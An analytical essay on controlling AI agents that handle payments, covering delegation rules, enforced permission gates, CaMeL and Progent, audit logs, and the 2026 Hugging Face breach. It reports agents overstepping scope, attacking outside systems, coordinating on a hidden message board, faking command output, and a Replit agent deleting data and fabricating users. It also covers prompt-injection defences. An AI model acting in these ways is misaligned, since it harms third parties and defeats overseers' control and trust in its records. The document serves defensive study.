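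Apparent authority depends on what outsiders reasonably believe because of something the principal has said or done. Suppose a firm tells its suppliers that Maria handles all its orders, but privately forbids her to spend more than €5,000. If she orders €20,000 of steel, the firm may have to pay, because the supplier had no way of knowing about the limit. An AI agent that negotiates from a company email address could also lead suppliers to believe it has authority it lacks. The AI is not an agent in the strict legal sense under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an authoritative American statement of this law, which limits that role to people, organisations, governments and other entities that can hold rights and obligations. Even so, a firm should tell the people who deal with its AI agent what the agent's limits are.

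Other parts of agency law transfer less well to AI. The law requires an agent to tell the principal about important facts that it knows or should know, but researchers cannot yet reliably establish what a model "knows". Principals watch their agents' work, but an AI agent may do too much, too quickly, for anyone to follow. Principals also use rewards and penalties, such as a share of the profits or the threat of a lawsuit. These work on people because they care about money, which software may not. Developers could program an AI to care about its own resources, but Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that this would create the very conflicts of interest that agency law exists to solve.

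Kolt adds that incentives often address the wrong problem. A human agent may do harm through disloyalty, but an AI agent often does harm because it cannot handle a situation. For example, an AI customer service agent may misstate a company's policy in an unfamiliar case. Kolt acknowledges limited but growing evidence that AI systems pursue something like self-interest.

This difference makes the gap in the AWS case matter more for an AI agent than for an engineer. An engineer whose role lets her delete a live system could lose her career by misusing that permission, and she usually has some idea of how her employer would react. To restrain an AI agent, the firm depends on the model's training and whatever limits the firm has set around the model.

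### Why a delegate should never hold more authority than the agent

A human agent is not normally allowed to appoint a subagent. Kolt gives two exceptions: when the agent reasonably believes, from something the principal has said or done, that the principal consents, and when an emergency arises and the agent cannot reach the principal. An AI agent can create subagents far more easily than a person can hire them. AutoGPT, an early AI agent, could create subagents to work on parts of a task.

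Where a firm does allow delegation, it needs this rule:

authority of the delegate ⊆ authority of the agent

The symbol ⊆ means that the delegate may do only what the agent itself may do. Without the rule, an agent with a limit of €5,000 could start a second agent with a limit of €50,000 and pass it the large invoices. The first agent could get around any limit this way. The rule also follows from the fact that the agent has only the authority the firm gave it, and it can't pass on more than it has.

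The rule is too weak for sums of money. Suppose the invoice agent starts ten helpers and gives each its own daily ceiling of €50,000. No helper has more authority than the agent, yet together they can spend €500,000 a day. The firm has to treat the ceiling as a shared budget, so that any amount allotted to a helper reduces what is left for the agent and the other helpers. A helper's authority should also lapse when the agent's does, so that a manager who revokes the agent's authority does not have to find each helper and revoke its authority separately.

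*When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026), a student essay, describes a Google DeepMind proposal for "Delegation Capability Tokens", which would attach a statement of permitted authority to each handover in an agent's plan. That authority would come from the task above the handover rather than from the wording of a request.

A delegate can also be human. Kolt mentions an experiment in which researchers used GPT-4 to recruit an online worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. The invoice agent might email the firm's treasurer and ask her to pay €40,000. She has more authority than the agent, so the rule cannot simply forbid the request. The firm has to make sure she knows the decision is hers and doesn't assume the agent has already checked the invoice.

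### When every step is authorised and the result is not

Suppose the agent may also update suppliers' bank details. A fraudster posing as a supplier emails to say that the supplier has changed banks. The agent updates the file, and the next day it pays a genuine invoice for €4,800 to the account on file. The firm had authorised both actions, but together they resulted in a payment to the fraudster, which nobody had authorised.

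A check that examines one action at a time, however strict, cannot catch harm that comes only from a combination of actions. This is called the composition problem, and accountants faced it long before AI. One remedy is to divide the actions between people, and many firms do not let the same person change a supplier's bank details and release payments to that supplier. Another is to keep a running record of past actions and check each new one against it. For example, a supplier who wants to avoid a manager's approval could split a €20,000 bill into four invoices of €5,000, each small enough to pass a limit on single payments. A limit on the total each supplier can receive in a week would stop some of those payments.

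Huang attributes the problem to a mismatch of levels. People authorise a task in ordinary language, software permits individual operations, and the harm appears in the outcome. A log might record a user's 47 approvals but not the outcome they were leading to. Huang's main example is an agent made by the software company Replit. On the ninth day of a project, it deleted 1,206 executives' records from an investor's database and invented 4,000 users to cover the damage. The example fits the argument imperfectly, because deleting the records was itself harmful and a limit on deletions could have blocked it. The fraud with the bank details is harder to prevent, since each step is something the firm wants done.

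The DeepMind proposal would go further and allow a task to be assigned only if software can automatically verify its outcome. Huang infers from this that a user who cannot formally specify the outcome has granted a licence rather than defined a task. Invoice payments can meet this standard, because a program can check at the end of each day that every payment matches an order, a delivery and a bank account that somebody has confirmed by telephone.

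Checking outcomes works less well for the agent that must make $1 million. A program can verify the profit, but it cannot easily verify whether the agent earned it honestly, and Kolt warns that capable agents are likely to reach measurable goals at the expense of ones that are hard to measure. Checking outcomes therefore helps most with routine work, while open-ended tasks still require the firm to set limits on how the agent pursues them.

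### Do models stay within their scope?

If a firm only tells the agent about its limits, those limits hold only if the model follows them. On 28 September 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such an attack reaches its target through software the target relies on. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%.

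OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. In its system card, the safety report that comes with a new model, OpenAI says Astra stays within its authorised scope better than Sol does. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes the company's launch figures, in which Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. The Decoder reports on earlier AISI tests in which all five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks, at rates from 7.8% to 14.1%.

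| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI: unsanctioned supply-chain attack in simulation | 0% (smaller set of tests) | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| AISI: cheating on cybersecurity tasks | 11.4% | 12.6% | not among the five |
| OpenAI: went beyond the authorised target | no figure | 48% | 0% |

AISI ran its simulations without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and cautioned that the model may have behaved differently if it recognised a simulation. OpenAI was publishing figures about a product it was launching. But the results need not contradict each other, because the tests put models in different situations. GPT-5.5 also scored zero in one AISI test and 11.4% in another, so there seems to be no single rate at which a model exceeds its scope. A firm can't use any of these percentages to work out how often its invoice agent would overstep, and a good score on one test is a weak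 reason to leave a limit to the model's discretion.

OpenAI planned to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation, or on how it told users what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes went ahead with a project without asking for permission. Because OpenAI gave up a planned launch over this, the finding is hard to dismiss as a quirk of one outside test.

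### Does narrow authority defeat the purpose?

People delegate to save effort and to use abilities they lack. Kolt, drawing on Frankel, notes that a principal cannot easily reduce the risks of delegation without reducing its value. Even answering a request for clarification takes the principal time. An invoice agent that asked about every payment would still leave the clerk 72 seconds for each decision.

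GPT-6.1 Astra shows the same tension inside a model. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it became less prone to stopping before a task is complete, which OpenAI calls "model laziness", but worse at keeping to users' limits. Jain said it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while having it push through obstacles. It is useful for an agent to work around a missing file but dangerous for it to work around a refused payment.

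The objection is strongest against a single level of autonomy for everything an agent does. Graded autonomy sets the level by type of action. AutoGPT's developers, for instance, began by requiring the user's consent and planned to ask for it only on select actions later. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, propose that ambiguous or high-consequence cases go automatically to a higher level of review. For the invoice agent, the levels might look like this:

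| Level | What the agent does | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest | Drafts a payment, which a person checks and enters | New suppliers |
| Act on approval | Pays once a person has agreed | Invoices over €500, or changed bank details |
| Act and report | Pays, then lists the payments for the clerk that evening | Invoices up to €500 from known suppliers, with a matching order |
| Act alone | Pays, and reports only errors | Nothing |

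Suppose 360 of the day's 400 invoices fall under "act and report" and average €110. They total €39,600, which is within the daily ceiling. The clerk has twelve minutes for each of the remaining 40. She makes a tenth as many decisions but has time to look into each one, so the agent saves most of the work and her control over the larger payments improves.

Grading does not remove the risk. A fraudster who learns the threshold can send invoices for €499, and 100 of those would use up nearly all of the day's ceiling. Managers may also raise the threshold after a quiet year, although a year of ordinary invoices is little evidence of how the agent would handle a clever forgery. Huang describes a framework by Engin and Hand that would monitor this kind of drift by tracking changes in an agent's cumulative authority. Stix and colleagues recommend weighing the benefits of wider permissions against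 the risks of reduced human oversight, and warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more permissions.

A firm can also suddenly lose the basis for its grading when the developer replaces the model. Nguyen does not list this among the changes that call for renewed authorisation, but the example of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that it should be included. After the switch to that model, an agent that had earned a higher threshold on the earlier one would have become better at finishing its tasks but worse at staying within its limits.

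## Permissions enforced from outside the model

An instruction limits a model only if the model follows it. Suppose the firm writes "never pay more than €5,000" in the text it gives its invoice agent. The model receives this sentence as input, along with invoices and emails from strangers, and may still request a larger payment. With an enforced permission, the payment service rejects every transfer above €5,000, so a request for €5,001 fails whatever the model has read. The second of the seven criteria requires limits of this kind.

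In 2025, a Replit agent deleted an investor's records despite written instructions not to make changes. It could do so because its access to the live database included permission to delete. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, later announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. An agent with access only to the development database cannot delete live records, even if it ignores its instructions.

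### Safeguards written as instructions

Li and colleagues used their benchmark, ControlBench, to measure how much written safeguards restrain an agent. It has 900 tasks, 150 in each of six categories, such as evading rules or gathering information about internal systems. Each task sets an objective that conflicts with an explicit restriction, and the agent counts as failing to yield if it materially advances the forbidden behaviour anyway. Li and colleagues ran the tasks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the model.

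| Set-up | What it adds | Failure to yield, all tasks | Failure to yield, internal information-gathering |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw alone | Nothing beyond the model's own training | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| With SafeSkills | Safety skills from a public directory | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| With AutoSkills | Software that selects skills for each task and writes new ones after failures | 0.59 | 0.91 |

A skill in these tests is an instruction in ordinary language, such as one to refuse to archive sensitive system folders. None of the set-ups guaranteed that a restriction would hold for a whole session. We therefore learn from the results about adding instructions to an agent that often disregards them, but very little about enforced permissions.

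Even AutoSkills' small improvement of 0.04 is uncertain. If the runs were independent, chance alone could easily produce a difference that size between two sets of 900 tasks. The plain agent also ran in a different computing environment, with a time limit of 900 seconds instead of 600 and up to eight retries instead of five. The extra time and retries could have raised its failure rate and made the skills look more useful than they were.

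The way Li and colleagues built the benchmark also limits what it can show. Language models generated candidate tasks using known ways of getting around safety training, another model selected those with a clear conflict between objective and restriction, and people then revised these and chose the final 900. The model filter may have discarded conflicts that a model has trouble recognising. Because the tasks are adversarial by design, 0.63 does not estimate how often an agent would ignore a restriction in ordinary office work.

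A model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, also judged the outcomes. SafeSkills changed the result on only about 45 tasks, so the judge's mistakes could matter. Some failures were plans or advice, which a component that blocks actions would not have prevented.

### The reference monitor

Computer scientists worked on enforcing permissions long before AI agents existed. One panel studied how people with different security clearances could share a US Air Force computer. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the panel reported that designers had assumed a benign environment, so their controls could contain accidents but not deliberate attacks by users. Teams of experts had tried to break into such systems, and every known attempt had succeeded. The panel added that a failed attempt would have proved little, because testing can reveal flaws but cannot show that none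 remain.

The design that came out of this work is the reference monitor, a component that checks every request for access and can refuse it. It has to meet three requirements:

- It is always invoked, so no request can reach a protected object by another route.
- It is tamper-proof, so the programs it restrains cannot change it or its rules.
- It is small enough to verify, so people can inspect all of it and establish that it works.

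An enforcement point for an AI agent should check every relevant action, resist tampering and be verifiable, but it can fail each of these requirements. If the agent can also pay through the bank's website, it can bypass the check on its payment tool. If it can edit the file that contains its spending limit, it can raise the limit. A second AI model that reviews the agent's requests may catch many bad ones, but nobody can inspect a large model line by line and establish what it will refuse.

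*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out principles for building protection mechanisms (page reproduced in Levchenko's 2017 lecture slides, *Principles*). The best known is least privilege, the principle that every program and every user should operate with only the privileges the job requires. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also gives investigators fewer programs to examine when somebody misuses a privilege.

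Complete mediation requires checking every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by reusing the results of earlier checks. If the invoice agent's gate approves a supplier at nine o'clock and reuses that approval all day, a manager's freeze on that supplier at noon will have no effect until the next morning.

They also recommended that a system refuse access by default and list what it permits. A mistake in a list of permitted suppliers usually blocks a legitimate payment, and the supplier soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of banned suppliers lets a bad payment through, possibly without anyone noticing. Mechanisms should be small for a similar reason. People rarely attempt improper access in normal use, so an open route can go unnoticed for years unless somebody inspects the design, and a small design is easier to inspect.

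### One payment, step by step

Suppose the agent has already paid out €46,000 today and now reads an invoice for €4,800 from a paper supplier.

1. The model produces a request in the set format, naming the supplier, the invoice and the amount.
2. The scaffold passes the request to the gate, a small program on a server that the agent cannot alter. Only the gate holds the credentials for the bank.
3. The gate looks for prohibitions, such as a manager's freeze on this supplier, and finds none.
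4. It looks for a rule that permits the payment. According to the firm's own records, the supplier is on the approved list, the invoice matches an order, and the amount is below €5,000.
5. It adds the amount to the day's total. The result is €50,800, which exceeds the daily ceiling of €50,000, so the gate refuses.
6. It logs the refusal, puts the invoice in the clerk's queue and returns an error to the model.

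These checks do not depend on why the model made the request. An email claiming the finance director has lifted the ceiling might change the model's requests, but it would not change the figures stored on the gate's server.

After the error, the model might split the invoice and request two payments of €2,400, the first of which would fit under the ceiling. The gate can prevent this by requiring each payment to equal the invoice total.

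The difference from a filter that merely recognises most attacks grows with the number of attempts. If each attempt has probability p of getting through, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fraudster made 100 attempts, a filter that misses 1% of attacks would have about a 63% chance of letting at least one through. A correctly working gate that pays only approved accounts would refuse all 100 attempts to pay an unlisted account. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) proposes the general hypothesis that, under repeated attack, the chance of defeating a filter approaches certainty, while successful attacks on a sound gate level off at whatever its rules allow.

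### The confused deputy

A program can misuse a permission even if nobody has broken into it. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write files in its own home directory so that it could record usage statistics. The customers' billing file was in the same directory. Users could tell the compiler where to put debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing file.

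Hardy could not find a simple fix. The compiler couldn't refuse every file in the directory, because some users might have legitimate access to files there. It couldn't keep a list of sensitive files either, because the list would need updating whenever somebody added such a file. The code was correct until the company granted the extra permission. According to Hardy, the underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the company and the user, and no way to specify which one it was using.

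The invoice agent is in the same position because it has the firm's authority to pay but also takes in text from suppliers. If an invoice names a new bank account and the agent pays into it, the agent has used the firm's authority to do what a stranger asked. Security researchers use the term "indirect prompt injection" for text planted in a document to redirect a model. The compiler at least received the file name separately from its own code, but an AI agent receives instructions and data through a single channel, as *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* points out.

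Hardy's solution was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access the object it names. (The word has a different sense when we speak of a model's capability to write a transfer order.) The compiler would have held one ticket for the statistics file, and the user would have supplied another for the output. The user had no ticket for the billing file, so the compiler could not have overwritten it on the user's behalf.

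The firm could do the same by giving its agent a ticket to pay supplier 212 at the account on file. The payment tool would have no field for an account number, so a fraudster's number in an invoice could not redirect the payment.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, a design from 2025, separates instructions from data by dividing the work between two models. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the invoices and emails but has no access to tools. Separate software, called the interpreter, runs the program and makes the tool calls. Text in an invoice can therefore influence a value, such as the amount due, but it cannot add a step to the program.

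Values can do harm too, for example if an email supplies the wrong account number. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may read it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that before each tool call, a policy receives the proposed call, its values and their records, and returns "allow" or "deny". The firm could allow a payment only if the account number came from its supplier file. This policy would have caught the confused deputy, because it treats the same number differently depending on its source.

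Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL in systems where a coordinating agent delegates work to other agents. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, had helped design CaMeL. Across five models, applying CaMeL to each agent reduced the average rate of successful injections from 12.9% to 0.2%. The rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5% on GPT-4.1, but no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL. The researchers warn that stronger attacks than those in the benchmark might succeed against the unprotected GPT-5.5.

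On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL reduced agents' completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points with the two strongest models. One difficulty is that the planning model has to write its program before seeing what the tools return, so someone must document each tool's output format in advance.

The few attacks that still succeeded all crossed from one agent to another. For example, one agent might read invoices and pass a summary to another that pays them. The reading agent treats the invoice text as untrusted data, but the paying agent receives the summary as its instruction. Each agent follows CaMeL's rules, yet a stranger's text becomes a command. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any such system with an untrusted data source has this weakness, however well each agent is protected. They propose sending instructions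 and data between agents through separate channels. In their tests, no attack succeeded against this design, and usefulness fell by a further 3.2 points on average. The tests used no policies on values, so the results measure only the separation of plans from data.

### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, leaves the agent unchanged and checks each tool call before it runs. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on what the agent may pass to it. A fixed procedure applies prohibitions before permissions and blocks any call that no rule allows.

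The rules have to suit the task, and writing them by hand for every request would be impractical. Progent has a language model write the first set from the user's request, before it has seen any outside text. The model may then propose changes as the agent learns more. If P is the current set of rules, P′ the proposed one, and A(P) all the tool calls that P allows, Progent adopts the change automatically only when:

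A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The new rules must not allow anything the old ones forbade. A program for solving logical formulas checks this, so the outcome does not depend on the language model's judgment. Any expansion of permissions needs approval, either from a person or through a setting chosen in advance.

With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB, another benchmark. It did not noticeably reduce the agents' usefulness. These results cannot show that Progent is better than CaMeL, because the models and tests were different.

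The low rates also do not test Progent's central guarantee, because Shi and colleagues set the system to approve every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The rates therefore mainly show that a model can write fairly good rules for these tasks. When people reviewed the initial rules and every expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of changes needed approval, but the test did not measure how carefully busy staff would review such prompts.

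Progent may also not be invoked for every tool call. The easiest way to install it places it between the agent and outside services, so it does not cover tools built into the agent. By default, it responds to a blocked call by telling the agent to try other tools or arguments. This helps when a request was mistyped, but it makes any route the rules miss more dangerous.

### Boundaries in the wrong place

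An enforcement point can work as built and still have the wrong settings, like the overly broad role in Amazon's account of its outage or the open internet connection in AISI's evaluation. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations dating back to April. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during another evaluation that month. Tests like these ask a model to attack something, so the testers cannot rely on it to refuse and depend instead on the boundary around the test. A mistake in that boundary can harm people unconnected to the test.

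As Saltzer and Schroeder's point about normal use implies, the invoice agent may run for a year without anybody learning whether the gate would refuse a payment of €5,001. The firm can find out with little effort by regularly sending the gate requests it should refuse, including one for an unlisted account and one through every other route to the bank. As Anderson's panel warned, passing these tests would not prove that the boundary is sound, but failing one would reveal a gap before a fraudster used it.

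The firm also has to decide what happens when the gate breaks down. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a design that blocks the agent's actions whenever the component that checks them has an error. With this design, a fault would delay the invoice agent's payments, but late payments are usually easier to put right than fraudulent ones.

### Can a gate take account of purpose?

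A common objection to gates is that they check actions one at a time, without access to the purpose behind them. One result is the composition problem, in which every step is permissible but the whole is not. A single action, such as a payment, can also satisfy every rule and still be wrong.

*NOMOS* (2026) reports on gates that software derived from written policies. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the gates reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 46.5% to 0.0% with one model and from 44.1% to 0.0% with another. But those figures did not count some attacker-prompted payments that still went through to payees the system already knew. In a travel task, the gate let an agent email the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named, because the written policy did not forbid it.

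Shi and colleagues acknowledge this kind of limit in Progent, which cannot stop an attack that stays within the permissions the task needs, such as one that leads an agent to choose the attacker's product from several valid options. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* likewise predicts that most attacks that get past a sound gate will be manipulation within the rules.

A gate can still consider more than the single action, as the daily ceiling and CaMeL's records of where a value came from both do. The firm can also turn part of the purpose into facts that the gate can check, such as a delivery record from the warehouse. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) draws roughly this limit: gates help when the state of the system is enough to decide whether an action breaks a rule. A gate can therefore check whether paper was delivered, but not whether a consultant's report was worth €4,000.

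*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* reports from field testing that people tend to write overly strict rules when the stakes are high. If the rules are too narrow, the agent becomes so much less useful that developers switch the protection off entirely. However, *Reason Less, Verify More* observes that blocking a forbidden change can help an agent complete its task, because the change might have corrupted data the agent needed.

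The objection shows that a gate is not enough, but it gives no reason to rely on instructions instead. A model may notice that an invoice looks odd in a way the rules don't cover, so its judgment is useful within the limits the gate enforces. When that judgment fails, the daily ceiling still limits the loss. The firm may not discover the loss at once, because a wrongful payment that satisfies the rules, unlike a refused one, produces no error and looks like any other success to the agent and in its records.

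## Reviewable actions: establishing afterwards what happened

If a wrongful payment gets through the gate, somebody has to find it later. The third of the seven criteria is therefore reviewability, the ability to establish afterwards what the agent did.

People can mistake live monitoring, explanation and transparency for reviewability. Live monitoring means watching the agent while it works, so that someone can step in. If a clerk does this on a screen that keeps no history, nobody can check the next morning what she saw. An explanation gives reasons for an outcome. A model will explain a payment it made last March if asked, but it knows only what the text it is given says about that payment, so without a record its explanation is a guess. Transparency is openness about how a system works in general. A developer could publish its training methods and test results, and the firm might still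 be unable to find out who approved a particular invoice.

### What a record has to contain

For a single payment, a usable record has five parts.

| Part | Entry for one payment | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The finance manager's grant of 3 January; no separate approval | Who allowed this? |
| System | The model version, its instructions and the gate's rules on that day | Would today's agent do the same? |
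| Inputs | The invoice, the order and the supplier's bank details as they then stood | What did the agent have to go on? |
| Action | A request to pay €4,800 to supplier 212, and the gate's decision | What did the agent try to do? |
| Effect | The bank's confirmation, with the amount and the account | Where did the money go? |

The words "as they then stood" matter in the fraud where the agent first changes a supplier's bank details and then pays a genuine invoice. If the record only points to the supplier file, a reviewer who opens the file finds the fraudster's account there, and the payment looks correct.

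The action and its effect need separate entries in the record because they can differ. If the connection to the bank fails halfway, the agent may send its request again, and the bank may pay twice. Refusals, freezes and overrides belong in the record too. In Li and colleagues' proposed architecture, the layer that checks each tool call also keeps the audit log, which is sensible because every action has to pass through that layer.

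For anyone to rely on the record, it must also cover every route to the bank and every helper the agent starts. If ten helpers share one login, the log shows which login was used for a payment but not which helper made it.

It should be tamper-evident, so that a later change leaves a trace. A common method gives each entry a fingerprint, a short number computed from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

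hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here eᵢ is the text of entry i, and H is a function for which nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same result. If somebody alters entry 300, its fingerprint and every later one change. But a program that controls the whole log could recompute all of these fingerprints. The firm should therefore keep the log outside the agent's reach and send the latest fingerprint each evening to somebody else, such as its auditor.

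A record must also be understandable to someone who was not there, and the firm must keep it for as long as problems may take to appear.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act makes some of this compulsory for "high-risk" systems. The category includes recruitment software, such as the hiring program that ranks applicants, but probably not an agent that pays invoices. A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people identify risks, follow the system's performance after its sale and monitor its operation. The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

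None of these duties applies yet. The first had been due on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and postponed the duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as machinery.

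The duties are also fairly loose. The article on logging specifies minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, and it does not require tamper-evident storage. Logs have to be kept for only six months, so an employer that audits its hiring software once a year could find that half of the year's logs have been lawfully deleted.

In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found that none fully specifies what people must preserve when they stop a system.

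### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation, in which agents broke into Hugging Face, is the best test so far of whether people can reconstruct what AI agents did. In each of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, called ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. OpenAI ran the models with reduced safeguards to measure their full ability. OpenAI intended most agents to work alone and without open internet access, but many got round both restrictions. According to OpenAI's technical report, between 11 and 13 July agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face users' datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

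Hugging Face cut off the intruders and disclosed the attack on 16 July. It had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but could not tell which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to unusual activity in their own research systems. A day later they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and its investigators had found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. Until then Hugging Face did not know who was behind the actions it had listed, and OpenAI knew that its agents had misbehaved but had not identified a victim.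 They needed both sets of records to connect the actions to the agents. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* points out that OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

OpenAI had held relevant evidence for weeks. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board improvised on a service meant to supply software packages, and saw agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June staff responding to an alert traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and to a message board of this kind, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. After the service failed on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline, preserved its storage and rebuilt it, which cleared the board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders of that response did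 not know about the board or understand what the messages meant. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new board.

So the failure in June and early July was that nobody with the power to stop the evaluations had put the evidence together. The records existed, and several people had each seen part of the evidence. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as missing some signs and failing to act on others.

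### What the outside investigators established

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits. The investigators' two main sources were a copy of the message board, which yielded more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's actions and written reasoning.

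At first OpenAI gave the investigators only about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set, from a simple search for agents that had used the board. A reviewer who sees only the transcripts that the reviewed company considers relevant can't tell how common the behaviour was.

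To check how complete their transcripts were, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but that gaps within transcripts reduced the activity they could see to a little over 90%. The transcripts did not record the times of individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and tested their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

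They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. They had worked out within hours how to produce the flag, but believed the scoring software would also check how they got it, and they hoped to find clues about the scorer at Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this.

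This differs a good deal from what the public had heard in July.

| Question | Account in July | Account in August |
|---|---|---|
| How many agents attacked? | One or two, as outsiders understood it | About 700 |
| Which models? | GPT-5.6 Sol and an "even more capable pre-release model" | Mainly an internal research model of similar scale to Sol, never intended for release |
| What were they after? | Solutions to the test | Mainly clues about the scorer, according to the outside investigators |
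| When did the signs begin? | No earlier signs mentioned | In May, with an alert on 27 June |

The correction came in stages. OpenAI (2026) published its first account on 21 July and added a week later that the "pre-release" model was a research prototype. The reported number of attackers changed more, and Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) led with the new figure. Early accounts of incidents are often wrong, and OpenAI had called its findings preliminary. But anyone who judged the event in July did so on the understanding that a few stray agents were involved, when hundreds had worked together.

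Even the August reports do not fully agree about motive. Wijk and colleagues played down the theft of answers as a motive, but on the same day OpenAI named agents' attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. OpenAI also acknowledged that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after finding the correct flag, which fits the investigators' interpretation better.

### False entries in a genuine log

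The two reports are also hard to reconcile on whether the agents falsified the record. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. But Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of their set, in which an agent made it look as though it had run one command when it had run another. In one test, the transcript shows a command that should have returned "REAL", followed by the output "SPOOFTEST".

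OpenAI may have meant that no agent altered a stored log after the fact, and the investigators found no successful case of that either. A chain of fingerprints does not prevent entries that are false when recorded, because it protects whatever text goes in. The remedy is a second record from a source that the agent does not control. If the invoice agent's log shows a payment of €480 to supplier 212, the bank's statement will show whether the amount was actually €4,800.

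The only false entries Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests. They searched for subtler ones and found none, but they admit that a good enough falsification might leave no evidence.

### What stayed unknown

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. Agents went on to compromise more of OpenAI's own systems until 19 July. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the service that hosted it. The investigators think it unlikely that agents had deleted or changed messages in a way that mattered, but cannot rule it out. They also don't know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.

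The agreed scope excluded other questions, including how the behaviour arose in training and whether it belonged to a wider pattern. OpenAI had also deactivated and encrypted the main model, which was a reasonable precaution but prevented the investigators from running experiments on it. They could read what the model had done, but could not test what it would have done if, for example, the task had been solvable.

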